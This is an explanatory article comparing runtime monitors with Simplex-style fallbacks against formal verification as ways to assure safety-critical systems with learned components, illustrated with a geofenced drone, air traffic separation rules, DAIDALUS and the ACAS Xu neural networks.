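# Runtime monitors and verification of learned components as two ways to assure safety-critical machine learning

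## The two approaches and the terms they need

A safety-critical system, such as an aircraft, car or nuclear plant, is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause comparable damage. Engineers now build some of these systems around a learned component, a part such as a neural network whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written instructions. They can make such a system safe in two broad ways. They can leave the learned component untrusted and check the behaviour of the whole system while it runs, with something simpler ready to take over. Or they can show, before deployment, that the learned component itself meets a safety standard.

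Suppose a neural network steers a drone that is allowed to fly only inside a marked block of airspace, called a "geofence". With a runtime check, engineers don't have to assume anything about the network. A conventional navigation system tracks the drone's position, and when the drone gets too close to the edge, a conventional guidance system overrides the network and turns the drone back. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, use an aircraft of this kind as their example of a system that engineers can protect without any machine learning in the protective part. The alternative is to show in advance, by mathematics or extensive testing, that the network never steers the drone across the edge, so that no override is needed.

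In the drone example, "stay inside the fence" is an operational safety rule, a limit on the whole system's behaviour that a machine can check while the system runs. The runtime monitor checks the rule and raises an alarm when the drone has broken it or is about to. The fallback is the simpler action or controller that takes over after the alarm, in this case braking to a hover. A monitor and its fallback together form a guard.

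Verification means showing before use, by proof or by testing, that a component or system meets its safety criterion. The criterion can be a property ("never crosses the fence") or a maximum failure rate ("crosses it at most once in a million flights"). Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show this for every input in a stated range. Never crossing the fence is a closed-loop property because it depends on how the network, the drone's mass and motors, and the wind interact over time. "Within 50 metres of the fence, the network never commands more speed towards it" is a narrower claim about single outputs, and the drone could still coast across the fence even if that claim were proved.

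Perception is the part of a system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, for instance by picking out pedestrians in a camera image. The operational design domain is the set of conditions (places, weather, speeds, traffic) for which the designers intend the system. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers need an assurance case with either approach, but the evidence is about the guard if they use a runtime monitor and about the learned component if they use verification.

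### Why a neural network resists ordinary assurance

Engineers have assured the software in aircraft and reactors for decades, and the process they ordinarily use shows why a neural network needs something new. As Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, engineers begin with hazards, the circumstances that carry an unacceptable risk of harm. From the hazards they derive requirements, which state what the system must bring about in the world. From the requirements they derive specifications for the behaviour of the system and its parts, and from the specifications they write the code. They then check that the specifications satisfy the requirements and that the code satisfies the specifications, in both cases comparing one written thing with another. They also check whether any code that no requirement called for, such as the unused part of a software library, does harm.

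There is very little to compare a neural network against. Other components have a written functional specification, but a learned component's specification is its set of training examples, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out. That set is always incomplete, since nobody can collect every possible combination of camera image and lidar scan (lidar measures distance with laser light). Safety between the examples depends on assuming that an input between two training examples will get a response between theirs. This property is called smoothness, and some learning methods have difficulty achieving it.

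The implementation is no easier to review. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales, the French railways and others, treats it as a basic difference that data determine a learned component's behaviour, whereas instructions determine a classical algorithm's. A reviewer who finds a strange line of code can ask which requirement it serves, but that question has no answer for any single one of the millions or billions of numerical weights in a large network.

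Learned components can still be tested, but tests alone cannot show failure rates as low as aviation and driving require. Tests of conventional software never had to do this alone, because most of the assurance came from confidence in the design.

### What a monitor can enforce

A guard avoids all this because it never looks inside the network, but it can enforce only certain kinds of rule. Schneider (2000) worked out which kinds in *Enforceable Security Policies*. His monitor, designed for computer security, watches a program step by step and terminates it when the next step would break a policy. The argument also applies to any other monitor that has a record of what has happened so far but no information about what comes next.

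Write σ for one complete run of the system, finite or endless, and P(σ) for the claim that the run is acceptable. If a monitor is to enforce P, then P has to satisfy three demands:

1. P judges each run on its own. The monitor has only the present run to go on, so acceptability can't depend on what other runs would have looked like.
2. If a finite run τ is unacceptable, so is every run that begins with τ. The system might stop right after τ, and a monitor cannot count on some later step to redeem it.
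3. If a run σ is unacceptable, some finite opening stretch of σ is unacceptable too. Otherwise the moment for the alarm would never come.

Rules that meet these demands are called safety properties. Each forbids some bad event, and any violation can be detected within a finite stretch of behaviour.

"The drone never crosses the fence" is a safety property because the flight record up to a crossing is enough to prove the violation. "The drone eventually delivers its parcel" isn't one, because the delivery could still come, so an alarm would never be justified. A failure rate such as "at most one crossing in a million flights" isn't a safety property either, because it describes a population of flights and no single flight can violate it. Schneider's example of a policy that can't be judged one run at a time is a ban on information leaking from one variable to another, which depends on how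 the two vary across all the program's possible runs. Monitors may help a fleet achieve a low failure rate, but anyone claiming that rate has to establish it some other way.

Some safety properties also cannot be enforced by a monitor that can only halt the program. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may go without access to some resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. A violation can be detected in finite time, but halting the program cannot prevent it because time keeps passing. Halting would work if the limit counted program steps instead of seconds. This distinction is central for machines that move, though it looks like a technicality in computer security. When a drone's controller is shut off, the drone keeps its momentum, the wind keeps blowing and the battery keeps draining. A monitor can detect these things but cannot prevent them, so a guard for a vehicle needs something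 to replace the controller.

Schneider also points out that a monitor may enforce a stricter rule than the one that matters, because forbidding extra runs never violates a safety property. For example, drawing the fence 100 metres inside the real boundary is a legitimate way to allow for poor navigation. But this gives up useful airspace, and in the extreme case the rule permits no flights at all, which is safe but useless. Schneider also requires isolation, which means that the monitor receives every event that bears on the rule and the program it watches cannot tamper with it.

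### The Simplex arrangement

The best-known design for a guard with a working fallback is the Simplex architecture. Sha explains the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting routine that they have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify. They let the fast routine rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or alter any. They set a timer and check whether the output is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the fast routine is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list. The final output is therefore correct whatever the fast routine does, even if someone replaces it with a different routine or a person sorting by hand.

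Steering is harder than sorting, because there may be no way to tell whether a given command was the right one. Sha's answer is that it doesn't have to be right. The command only has to leave the vehicle in a state that the fallback can still handle. The arrangement is then a loop that runs many times a second:

1. The learned controller reads the current state x and proposes a command u.
2. The monitor predicts φ(x, u), the state that would follow one time step later.
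3. If φ(x, u) lies in a set C of recoverable states, a switch passes u to the motors unchanged.
4. Otherwise the switch sends the fallback's command instead.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) uses this filter with different notation. The filter depends on C, the set of recoverable states, which excludes some states inside the fence. Let d be the drone's distance from the fence, v its speed towards the fence, and a the rate at which the fallback can brake. Stopping takes a distance of v²/(2a), so the recoverable states are those with d ≥ v²/(2a). Suppose the drone is flying towards the fence at 20 metres per second and the fallback can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 50 metres to stop. If the drone is only 40 metres from the fence, it has broken no rule yet, but the fallback cannot stop it in time.

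Suppose the drone starts in C. At each step, either the network's command keeps it in C, or the fallback takes over while the drone is still in C and brakes, which keeps it in C until it stops. The drone therefore never leaves C, and because C contains no state beyond the fence, the drone never crosses the fence. This safety argument doesn't depend on how the network works. It still requires a proof, but only about a braking routine and a comparison between two numbers.

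A runtime monitor relies on assumptions about the world. If a tailwind halves the available braking to 2 metres per second squared, the drone needs 100 metres to stop. A monitor still set to the old figure switches to braking 50 metres from the fence, and the drone crosses it at about 14 metres per second even though the monitor has worked as designed.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the standard arrangement, with a verified fallback and a verified switch around an unverified controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot. It also describes designs that assume nothing in advance about the fallback. In these, the computer works out the fallback's path during operation, before it is needed, and keeps the most recent safe path in reserve. Researchers are still studying how to choose the switching rule. If C is too small, the fallback keeps interrupting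 a controller that was doing nothing dangerous, and if C is too large, the fallback starts too late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) sorts existing methods by how they trade computation during operation against excess caution, and concludes that they are limited by how well designers can characterise the region from which the fallback can recover.

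The scheme is not specific to machine learning. *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (Bak, 2009) uses it because formally verifying all of a machine's control software is often impractical, even when people wrote every line. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise. When the scheme is applied to machine learning, the learned component takes the place of the part that nobody could fully verify.

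### Conditions for each approach

A guard will work if engineers can write down the safety rule, the monitor can observe the state the rule refers to without relying on the learned component, and the fallback can bring the system to safety in time.

The geofenced drone meets the conditions easily. Its fence is a list of coordinates, conventional navigation supplies its position, and it can hover if it brakes early enough. A car in city traffic has more trouble, mostly with the second condition, because a monitor that checks the distance to a pedestrian must first detect the pedestrian, which usually requires learned perception. The third condition depends on the physics of the system. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, say the key question is how fast the system can change state and whether the switch to the fallback can happen before the state becomes unsafe.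 They list the claims an assurance case must support: the monitor detects trouble and hands over control early enough, the fallback can avoid the unsafe state once it has control, and neither the AI nor the monitor can make the fallback fail. The last claim is Schneider's isolation requirement applied to the fallback.

Designers can partly control whether the conditions hold. An autonomous shuttle bus needs sophisticated perception if it shares the road with cars and pedestrians, but not if it runs on its own isolated track. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend considering such changes before the concept is fixed. This is good advice, but it replaces a difficult problem with an easier one, and a taxi company may not have that choice.

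Verification requires a safety criterion that engineers can write down, assumptions about the surroundings that hold in use, and a proof or test that is practical for the system's size.

For the drone, "never crosses the fence" is easy to express in mathematics. To prove it, engineers need a model of the drone's motion and of the wind, and the proof holds only where that model is accurate. If the proof assumes gusts of up to 10 metres per second, it does not cover a gust of 15. In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2021) calls the difference between a design-time model of the surroundings and the real world the "reality gap", and argues that the operating environment is the biggest challenge outside the system itself. Testing has the same weakness. The National Academies report describes a detector that should raise an alarm when a learned component receives input unlike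 its training data. Engineers measure the detector's error rate on unfamiliar examples that they held back, but the rate is valid only if those examples represent the unfamiliar inputs that will occur in use, which nobody can check before deployment.

Here the monitor has an advantage because it works from the drone's actual position and speed, whereas the designers of a verified network had to anticipate every combination of the two. The monitor still depends on assumptions, as the tailwind showed. Verification has the advantage of needing no fallback, which matters because some vehicles may have no safe fallback in some situations. The remaining condition is that the work be feasible, and formal proof quickly becomes harder as networks grow.

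### Guards, proof and the disagreement between them

Bloomfield, of City St George's in London, and Rushby, of the research institute SRI, call the two approaches the "dependability" and "trustworthiness" perspectives. Under the dependability perspective, designers trust learned components as little as possible and surround them with guards. Under the trustworthiness perspective, they seek assurance for the learned components themselves, through careful training, analysis, testing and restriction. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the labels are a little awkward, since safety engineers ordinarily treat the two words as synonyms.

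Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish the two approaches by how much "credit" an assurance case takes for the good behaviour of the learned parts. A pure dependability case takes none, and a pure trustworthiness case takes full credit. Real systems fall in between, because many guards need some learned perception of their own. They would put a simpler guard around such a guard, and so on down to something that engineers can assure conventionally. Nuclear power already has similar layers. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system intervenes to keep the plant within a safe range while it continues to operate, and a shutdown system stops it. Only the shutdown system carries the safety guarantee. The limitation system is there largely to keep shutdowns rare, because they are disruptive and expensive.

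Bloomfield and Rushby prefer guards because of the missing specifications. Engineers can claim that a component is free of faults only if they understand it thoroughly, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider that infeasible for machine learning at present. They acknowledge that a monitor and a fallback add complexity and can introduce failures, and that a crude fallback that cuts in too often makes a system unacceptable to its users. They also grant that both perspectives have merit when carried out well. They are less conciliatory in their later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), where they call the attempt to "align" opaque learned systems intractable and urge engineers to stop pursuing safe AI and instead build systems that use AI safely.

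The terms "safe AI" and "safe use of AI" come from Winther and Fredriksen of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology. "Safe AI" means that the AI itself must meet the safety standard, while "safe use of AI" means that the system must meet it whatever the AI does. They argue that insisting on safe AI limits which techniques engineers can use and how freely the AI can learn, which removes part of the reason for using it. If an independent safety function already protects the system, an erratic AI becomes a reliability problem because it triggers that function too often, which is annoying and expensive but doesn't hurt anyone. The AI can even keep learning in service, because the assurance case treats it as a black box from the start.

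The argument is convincing for plants and machines that already have such a safety function. Winther and Fredriksen concede that without one, the monitor and the old controller have to ensure safety themselves. They also recognize that a monitor which vets the AI's outputs limits the AI's performance, since it rejects every command that breaks its rule, even when that command is better than anything the rule allows. Their example from driving is less persuasive. They propose to keep cars in lane with a radiating cable under the road surface, which would work only on roads that have one, and to avoid collisions with radar or lidar and simple rules.

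The opposite hope is that proof will make monitors unnecessary. Proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" reflect this hope. Proof is appealing because it covers every case in its stated range, including rare ones that tests would miss, and does so before anyone is at risk. Schneider notes that a program needs no monitor if analysts can prove that it obeys its policy. He describes a scheme in which the proof comes with the program, so that a computer can check it before the program runs. Even Winther and Fredriksen call formal verification of AI very attractive for the level of trust it would bring, and set it aside only because they think it impractical for large networks.

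Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposals speculative because of their general view that avoiding faults requires an understanding of the component that nobody has. This objection is stronger for some components than for others. Software can compute bounds on a small network's output over a range of positions and speeds without anyone understanding the weights, so opacity alone doesn't prevent proof. The obstacles are the size of the network and, for some tasks, the lack of a precise criterion for correctness. The National Academies report raises the question of how to specify that an image contains a car. Nobody has a formula for that, so nobody can yet prove that a vision network detects cars correctly.

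## Monitoring aircraft separation without relying on machine learning

Air traffic controllers already work to a safety rule that a computer can check. A separation standard sets the smallest distance allowed between two aircraft, called the separation minimum. Two aircraft must be far enough apart either vertically or horizontally, so they break the rule only when both distances are too small at once.

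Human air traffic controllers must keep aircraft apart by set minimum distances. If a learned agent chose the headings and altitudes instead, a conventional program could enforce the same minimums.

### The minima and the reasons for their size

ICAO's *Air Traffic Management* (Doc 4444, 2016, with amendments to November 2024), the procedures manual of the United Nations' civil aviation agency, gives the international minimums. Aircraft must be 1,000 feet apart vertically below flight level 290 (roughly 29,000 feet) and 2,000 feet apart at or above it. Where countries have agreed on it for a region, the 1,000-foot minimum applies up to flight level 410. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies this smaller minimum over the United States, but only to eligible aircraft, according to its *Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum (RVSM)*.

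ICAO's minimum horizontal separation under radar or similar surveillance is 5 nautical miles (a nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres, and "miles" below are nautical). National authorities may reduce it to 3 miles where the surveillance is good enough, and to 2.5 miles between aircraft that are lined up for the same runway and within 10 miles of it.

American controllers follow order JO 7110.65, whose current edition dates from February 2025. Its chapter on radar, FAA's *Radar Separation*, sets the minimum near airports at 3 miles for aircraft less than 40 miles from a single radar antenna and 5 miles for those farther out. Between airports, the minimum is generally 5 miles below flight level 600 and 10 miles at or above it.

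Separation minimums are this large partly because of measurement error. ICAO tells authorities to set the minimum based on the sensor's accuracy, including the effect of the aircraft's distance from the radar. A radar measures direction as an angle, so an error of a tenth of a degree misplaces an aircraft by 0.07 miles when it is 40 miles away and by 0.35 miles when it is 200 miles away.

The separation minimum also depends on how long a controller needs to intervene. Over oceans, where controllers often cannot speak to pilots directly by ordinary radio, ICAO allows a surveillance-based minimum of 15 miles if the communications link is fast enough and a backup link lets the controller resolve a conflict within nine minutes.

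Some minima address hazards other than midair collisions. A large aircraft leaves turbulent air behind it, so ICAO requires 6 miles between a "heavy" aircraft and a "light" one following it to land, and 8 miles if the leader is a "super". The 2.5-mile minimum applies only if landing aircraft clear the runway within 50 seconds on average, since otherwise the next one would arrive while the runway was still occupied.

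Better equipment allows smaller separation minima. In August 2026 the FAA issued *Micro-EARTS 3 Mile Operations*, a notice that lets more en-route facilities use 3-mile separation at and below flight level 230 because their displays combine several surveillance sources. ICAO asks controllers to add distance in exceptional circumstances, such as a hijacking or navigational trouble, but warns that excessive separation impedes traffic.

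### Predicting a breach

A monitor that waited for two aircraft to come within 5 miles would be too late, so it has to predict. Let s be the horizontal position of one aircraft relative to the other, and v its relative velocity. If neither aircraft turns or changes speed, the distance between them after time t is |s + tv|, and the square of that distance is

|s|² + 2t(s·v) + t²|v|².

This is a parabola in t, and its lowest point gives the time of closest approach:

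t = −(s·v)/|v|².

Substituting this time into |s + tv| gives the miss distance, which simplifies to √(|s|² − (s·v)²/|v|²). If s·v is positive, the aircraft are moving apart and their closest approach is in the past.

Suppose two aircraft at the same level fly in opposite directions at 480 knots each, on parallel tracks 3 miles apart, and are 20 miles apart along the track. They close at 960 knots, or 16 miles a minute. Their relative position is s = (20, 3) miles and their relative velocity is v = (−16, 0) miles a minute, so s·v = −320 and |v|² = 256. The closest approach comes after 320/256 = 1.25 minutes, or 75 seconds, and the miss distance is 3 miles.

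The two aircraft break the 5-mile minimum before they pass each other. Their tracks are 3 miles apart, so the distance between them falls to 5 miles when they have 4 miles left to close along the track (3² + 4² = 5²). They reach that point after 60 seconds, having closed 16 miles, and stay within 5 miles of each other until 90 seconds have passed. They break the rule for 30 seconds but never come closer than 3 miles. A monitor for this rule can therefore fail completely without causing a collision, a margin that few other monitors have.

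The same formula can test remedies. If one aircraft immediately turns 12 degrees away from the other, the miss distance grows to 5.1 miles, ignoring the few seconds that the turn takes. If it turns 12 degrees the wrong way, the miss distance shrinks to 0.9 miles. If the aircraft waits 45 seconds, the necessary turn grows to about 31 degrees. An airliner banked at 25 degrees turns only about one degree a second at this speed, so the turn would take half a minute, and only 15 seconds remain. A climb at 2,000 feet a minute would also take 30 seconds to gain the required 1,000 feet. The alarm therefore has to come while a known manoeuvre still works, as in the Simplex arrangement.

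### "Well clear" and DAIDALUS

The 5-mile rule depends on a controller with a surveillance display. American regulations also require pilots to watch for other aircraft and "pass well clear" of them, but don't define this numerically. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to judge this by eye, so engineers had to define the phrase mathematically. Dutle (2024), in *Formal Methods in the Field Air*, recounts how a research panel considered several candidate definitions, at first using experiments, pilots' experience and other subjective measures. NASA then wrote down properties that any sensible definition should have and began to prove or disprove them for each candidate.

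Four of the properties show what can go wrong with an alarm:

- Symmetry: both aircraft reach the same verdict, so neither carries more of the burden.
- Local convexity: if neither aircraft manoeuvres, they lose well-clear status during at most one stretch of time. An alert cannot vanish and then return.
- Convergence: that stretch includes the moment of closest approach, so the alert doesn't end too early.
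- Extensibility: smaller thresholds give a smaller volume nested inside the larger one, so alerts grow steadily more severe.

According to NASA, such properties helped the panel discard two of the three proposed definitions.

Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues, in *DAIDALUS*, set out a definition of this kind in 2015, along with software that applies it. DAIDALUS stands for "Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems". It contains no learned part, unlike the neural networks that others have proposed for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system. Two aircraft lose well-clear status if they are too close both vertically and horizontally. By default, too close vertically means within 450 feet. They are too close horizontally if either of these holds:

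1. They are within 4,000 feet of each other now.
2. Their predicted miss distance is at most 4,000 feet, and a quantity called modified tau lies between 0 and 35 seconds.

If D is the 4,000-foot threshold, modified tau for converging aircraft is (D² − |s|²)/(s·v), which is roughly the time until their distance shrinks to D. Using time as well as distance extends the volume farther in front of fast traffic. The two aircraft in the example above stay well clear throughout, because 4,000 feet is 0.66 miles and they pass 3 miles apart. If their tracks were half a mile apart, they would lose well-clear status 35 seconds before the closest approach, while still more than 9 miles apart. An aircraft catching up from directly behind at 60 knots would lose well-clear status at about one mile.

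DAIDALUS first computes the period during which two aircraft will not be well clear. It then checks the turns, speed changes and climbs that its own aircraft could make, and marks the ranges that lead to a conflict with any other aircraft. The remote pilot sees these ranges, called conflict bands, on a display and picks a manoeuvre outside them. If every available manoeuvre lies inside a conflict band, the software looks for the ones that restore well-clear status soonest while keeping the aircraft a smaller minimum distance apart.

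NASA's engineers proved several properties of these algorithms in the Prototype Verification System (PVS), a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof people construct in it. As Dutle summarises them, the detection algorithm includes a moment in its conflict period if and only if the aircraft, projected straight ahead, would not be well clear then. If the guidance marks a manoeuvre as free, there is no conflict along that path within the lookahead time. The software also issues an alert if and only if its guidance marks the present course as a conflict, so a pilot never gets an alert together with advice to stay on course.

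The proofs are about mathematical models rather than the code that aircraft run. To check that the code matches the models, Muñoz and colleagues ran the models and the Java and C++ versions on 95 difficult encounters, devised with the US Air Force and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and averaging about 180 time steps each. For each band, they compared the answers at 400 random points and counted the bands as different if more than 1% of the points disagreed. Fewer than 0.1% of the time steps showed a disagreement. This is good evidence that the code matches the models, but it comes from testing and covers only these encounters.

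A more important limit is that the theorems assume other traffic flies in a straight line at constant speed. They establish that the software's conclusions follow correctly from this assumption, but they cannot establish that the other pilot will fly that way. Even so, DAIDALUS has become the reference implementation in the American performance standard for detect-and-avoid systems, and Dutle reports that systems in current use have adopted it.

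### Putting a learned controller behind the check

One of ICAO's rules for human controllers could almost serve as the specification of a runtime monitor. A controller may not clear an aircraft for any manoeuvre that would reduce its distance from another aircraft below the applicable minimum. The rule applies to proposed commands, regardless of how the controller arrived at them.

For a learned agent, the check would work like this:

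1. The agent proposes a new heading, speed or level for one aircraft.
2. A conventional program projects the resulting path and computes the miss distance to every other aircraft nearby.
3. If all the minima hold, the command goes to the aircraft.
4. If not, the program blocks it and the aircraft keeps its present course, or takes the smallest conflict-free change if the present course also leads to a conflict.

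In the example of the two opposing aircraft, the program would allow the agent's 12-degree turn away from the other aircraft but block a 12-degree turn toward it.

Step 4 also provides a fallback, which is to keep every aircraft on its current course. If the aircraft are on straight paths that do not conflict, this is safe for as long as the projection holds, so the program can reject any proposal from the agent without computing an alternative. An aircraft cannot stop in the air as a drone can, but holding its course serves the same purpose for a while.

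*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines how such designs fit the patterns that aviation already uses. Civil aviation grades the rigour of development from level A, the strictest, to level E. When a monitor checks an active function, engineers can develop a simple monitor to level A and the complicated function to a less demanding level, such as C. A neural network with no monitor or backup must meet the full safety requirement alone, which Fenn and colleagues think is unlikely to be acceptable for anything beyond minimal requirements. They see no broadly accepted techniques for determining the relevant failure rates of learned components, and no agreed way to demonstrate their assurance.

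They also point out that the monitor pattern assumes that losing the function matters less than getting a wrong output from it. This is only partly true of air traffic. Blocking one bad turn is harmless, but if the program blocks command after command, the aircraft keep flying towards the edge of the sector, bad weather and each other. The system therefore also needs their backup pattern, in which a second controller can do the job at a basic level. A human controller or a conventional algorithm could fill that role, with wider spacing and fewer aircraft.

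A trial of a learned controller would have to measure extra distance flown, delay and the number of overruled commands, as well as losses of separation. A controller that the monitor overrules every few minutes may have a perfect safety record and still be useless, because the monitor is keeping the aircraft apart. The distance, delay and overrule counts all depend heavily on traffic density.

### When positions are missing or wrong

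Separation seems to meet the three conditions for a guard. The rule is geometric, and the avoidance manoeuvres are turns, climbs and changes of speed that every pilot knows. Observation is easier here than for a car in city traffic because aircraft transmit data about themselves. Transponders answer radar signals with an identity and an altitude, and many aircraft also broadcast their satellite-derived position through a system called ADS-B. For each nearby aircraft, DAIDALUS needs an identifier, latitude, longitude, altitude, speeds and direction of flight, none of which has to be extracted from camera images.

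The cooperation can fail, for example when a transponder stops working after take-off. ICAO asks controllers to try to let such a flight continue to its destination, but in some traffic situations they may have to send it back or have it land elsewhere. Aircraft that never carried a transponder are harder to handle. Primary radar can detect them by their echo, but an ordinary echo gives no altitude, so a monitor cannot determine whether vertical separation exists. Primary radar also works only if the aircraft reflects well. The FAA lets controllers apply radar separation to an aircraft they have not identified only under several conditions, including that its type should give an adequate return, which a small plastic drone might not. If an aircraft returns no echo and does not report its position, a monitor gives no protection against it, even if the monitor works perfectly on reported positions.

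False positions are worse in one respect, because they look like good data. ADS-B messages are not authenticated, so an attacker can report an aircraft that doesn't exist or give a false position for a real one. Radar provides a partial check, since ordinary arithmetic is enough to compare a reported position with the measured range and direction.

Equipment that no one has tampered with can also produce false positions, and Dutle describes one such case. An ADS-B message has only 35 bits for the position, too few for a precise location anywhere on Earth. The standard therefore divides latitude into zones, and the aircraft sends only its position within a zone. With 60 zones around the full circle, each zone is 360 miles tall and is divided into 131,072 bins of about 5 metres. About 1,800 places on the globe share any one message. The receiver finds the right one by combining two messages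 that use slightly different zones, 60 in one and 59 in the other. This requires that the aircraft has not moved too far between the two messages.

Pilots and manufacturers reported that some equipment gave inaccurate positions, and an FAA official suggested that NASA's formal methods team investigate. The team modelled the scheme in PVS and found that the published decoding requirements were wrong. A receiver could follow them and still choose the wrong zone, which would place an aircraft hundreds of miles from its true position. The team corrected the requirements and produced verified versions of the algorithm. The system used no machine learning, but a monitor built from such conventional parts can still inherit an error from the standard they follow. The proofs about DAIDALUS would not have revealed this error because they cover only what happens after the positions have arrived.

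When sensors are imprecise but still working, the monitor needs wider thresholds. *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*, by Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, describes later additions to the software that account for this imprecision. If all surveillance is lost, ICAO's manual procedure has controllers plot the last known positions, move the aircraft to a form of separation that doesn't need radar and, if necessary, limit how many more may enter the area. If controllers cannot arrange non-radar separation at once, they may temporarily use flight levels spaced by half the normal vertical minimum.

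### Crowded airspace and needless alarms

With two aircraft, there is nearly always a way to avoid a conflict if the alarm comes early, but extra traffic can remove it. In the earlier example, two aircraft, A and B, fly in opposite directions, with B's track 3 miles to the left of A's. Suppose a third, C, flies alongside A in the same direction, 6 miles to its right. A and C are legally separated, and A's obvious remedy is to move right, away from B. But the tracks of B and C are only 9 miles apart, and A needs 5 miles on each side, so no position between them satisfies the rule as B passes. A has to climb or descend, or C has to move first, and other traffic may also limit where C can go.

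DAIDALUS correctly combines the conflict bands from all nearby aircraft. As traffic thickens, the bands cover more of the available manoeuvres and may eventually cover all of them. Muñoz and colleagues provide for the case in which the search for a recovery manoeuvre also fails. The software then marks the whole range as conflict, because no recovery is possible within the aircraft's performance and the lookahead time. This output is accurate, but it offers the pilot no recovery manoeuvre, so the third condition for a guard, a fallback that works in time, is no longer met.

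Without intervention, conflicts would increase faster than the number of aircraft. Suppose aircraft fly straight at one level on random headings. Each will then have about 2Rρu breaches of minimum separation an hour, where R is the minimum separation, ρ is the number of other aircraft per square mile and u is their average relative speed. If all the aircraft fly at 480 knots, u is about 610 knots. With five other aircraft in a square 100 miles on a side and a 5-mile minimum, each aircraft would have about three breaches an hour. Doubling the traffic would double that rate for each aircraft and quadruple the total. Real traffic has far fewer breaches because controllers assign routes and levels in advance. A last-minute guard relies on that planning to keep the number of simultaneous conflicts low.

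The calculation also shows that widening R from 5 miles to 10 would double the number of alarms without any change in the danger. Some alarms are needless even with the right minimum, because the monitor projects each aircraft's path in a straight line. For example, an aircraft may be climbing towards flight level 330, where its pilot will level off, while another passes overhead at 340. They will be 1,000 feet apart, as the rule requires, but a program that uses only the present rate of climb predicts that the first aircraft will rise through the other's level and raises an alarm. Giving the program the cleared level would prevent this, but the monitor would then assume that the pilot will level off, which is one of the things it ought to check.

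The same projection can also warn late. Suppose two airliners fly side by side in the same direction, 6 miles apart and at equal speed, so the predicted miss distance is 6 miles. If one begins a 30-degree turn towards the other, at the bank angle used earlier, their separation falls below the 5-mile minimum in about half a minute. The monitor gives less warning than that, because the first seconds of the turn look harmless. But the minimum is large enough that the turning aircraft still needs more than another minute to reach its neighbour's track, which leaves time for an instruction and a response.

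Needless alarms matter because people learn to ignore them. An automated fallback avoids this by responding to every alarm with a manoeuvre, but in dense traffic a needless manoeuvre can create a conflict. Designers can shorten the lookahead to reduce the number of alarms, but this leaves less time to act, and the right setting cannot be determined by proof.

### The geofence, an easier case

The monitor on the geofenced drone also needs no machine learning, and it avoids most of the difficulties above. The fence is fixed, so the monitor has to track only the drone and doesn't depend on another vehicle's transponder or avoidance manoeuvres. Nothing like the three-aircraft conflict arises either, as long as the drone can brake and hover.

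ICAO's method for setting the distance between routes, which adds a buffer to an allowance for navigational error, also works well for setting the size of the margin. The drone flying at 20 metres per second needed 50 metres to brake. If its position may be wrong by 5 metres, and a full second passes between the measurement and the start of braking, it needs another 25 metres. The monitor should therefore act at 75 metres. Engineers can measure each of these quantities on the actual drone.

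The weak point is again the position estimate. If the satellite signal fails, the drone can estimate its movement from its own motion sensors for a while, but the error grows, so the margin must also grow until the drone lands. The fence does not account for people below, whom the drone could hit as it lands.

A drone that shares airspace with other traffic needs both a geofence monitor and a separation monitor, and the two can conflict. Suppose a helicopter approaches while the drone is close to the geofence, and the only turn that keeps the two aircraft well clear of each other crosses the boundary. Both monitors are working correctly, but the drone can't satisfy both rules. Engineers have to decide before the flight which rule takes priority, and the decision depends on whether there is an empty field or a runway beyond the geofence.

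## Verifying the neural networks proposed for aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, used when ordinary separation fails. It tracks a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, and advises its own aircraft which way to turn. The standard design looks up its advice in a large table. Researchers proposed replacing the table with neural networks, which are small enough that a mathematical proof about their behaviour could realistically succeed. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, call the system one of the most popular benchmarks for network verification.

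### A two-gigabyte table and 45 small networks

ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories each second. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed. The other four are a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees a second and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees a second.

Engineers compute the table before any flight. They divide all possible encounters into a grid of states and give every advisory a score in every state. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the method for two systems of their own modelled on early versions of the ACAS X family. The score Q(s, a) of advisory a in state s satisfies

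Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′).

Here R is an immediate reward, negative for near collisions and for alerts. T is the probability that state s′ follows one second later, and the sum runs over all such states. The maximum is over the next advisory a′, and γ is a discount factor that makes the calculation converge. Engineers start with every score at zero and apply the formula repeatedly until the scores settle. Because alerts are penalized too, the table's advisories cause fewer needless turns but leave a slightly higher risk of collision, and they do not rule out collisions.

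The table grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe an encounter. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table for ACAS Xu takes up more than 2 GB. Certified aircraft computers have little memory, so engineers approximated the table with 45 neural networks, which together need less than 3 MB.

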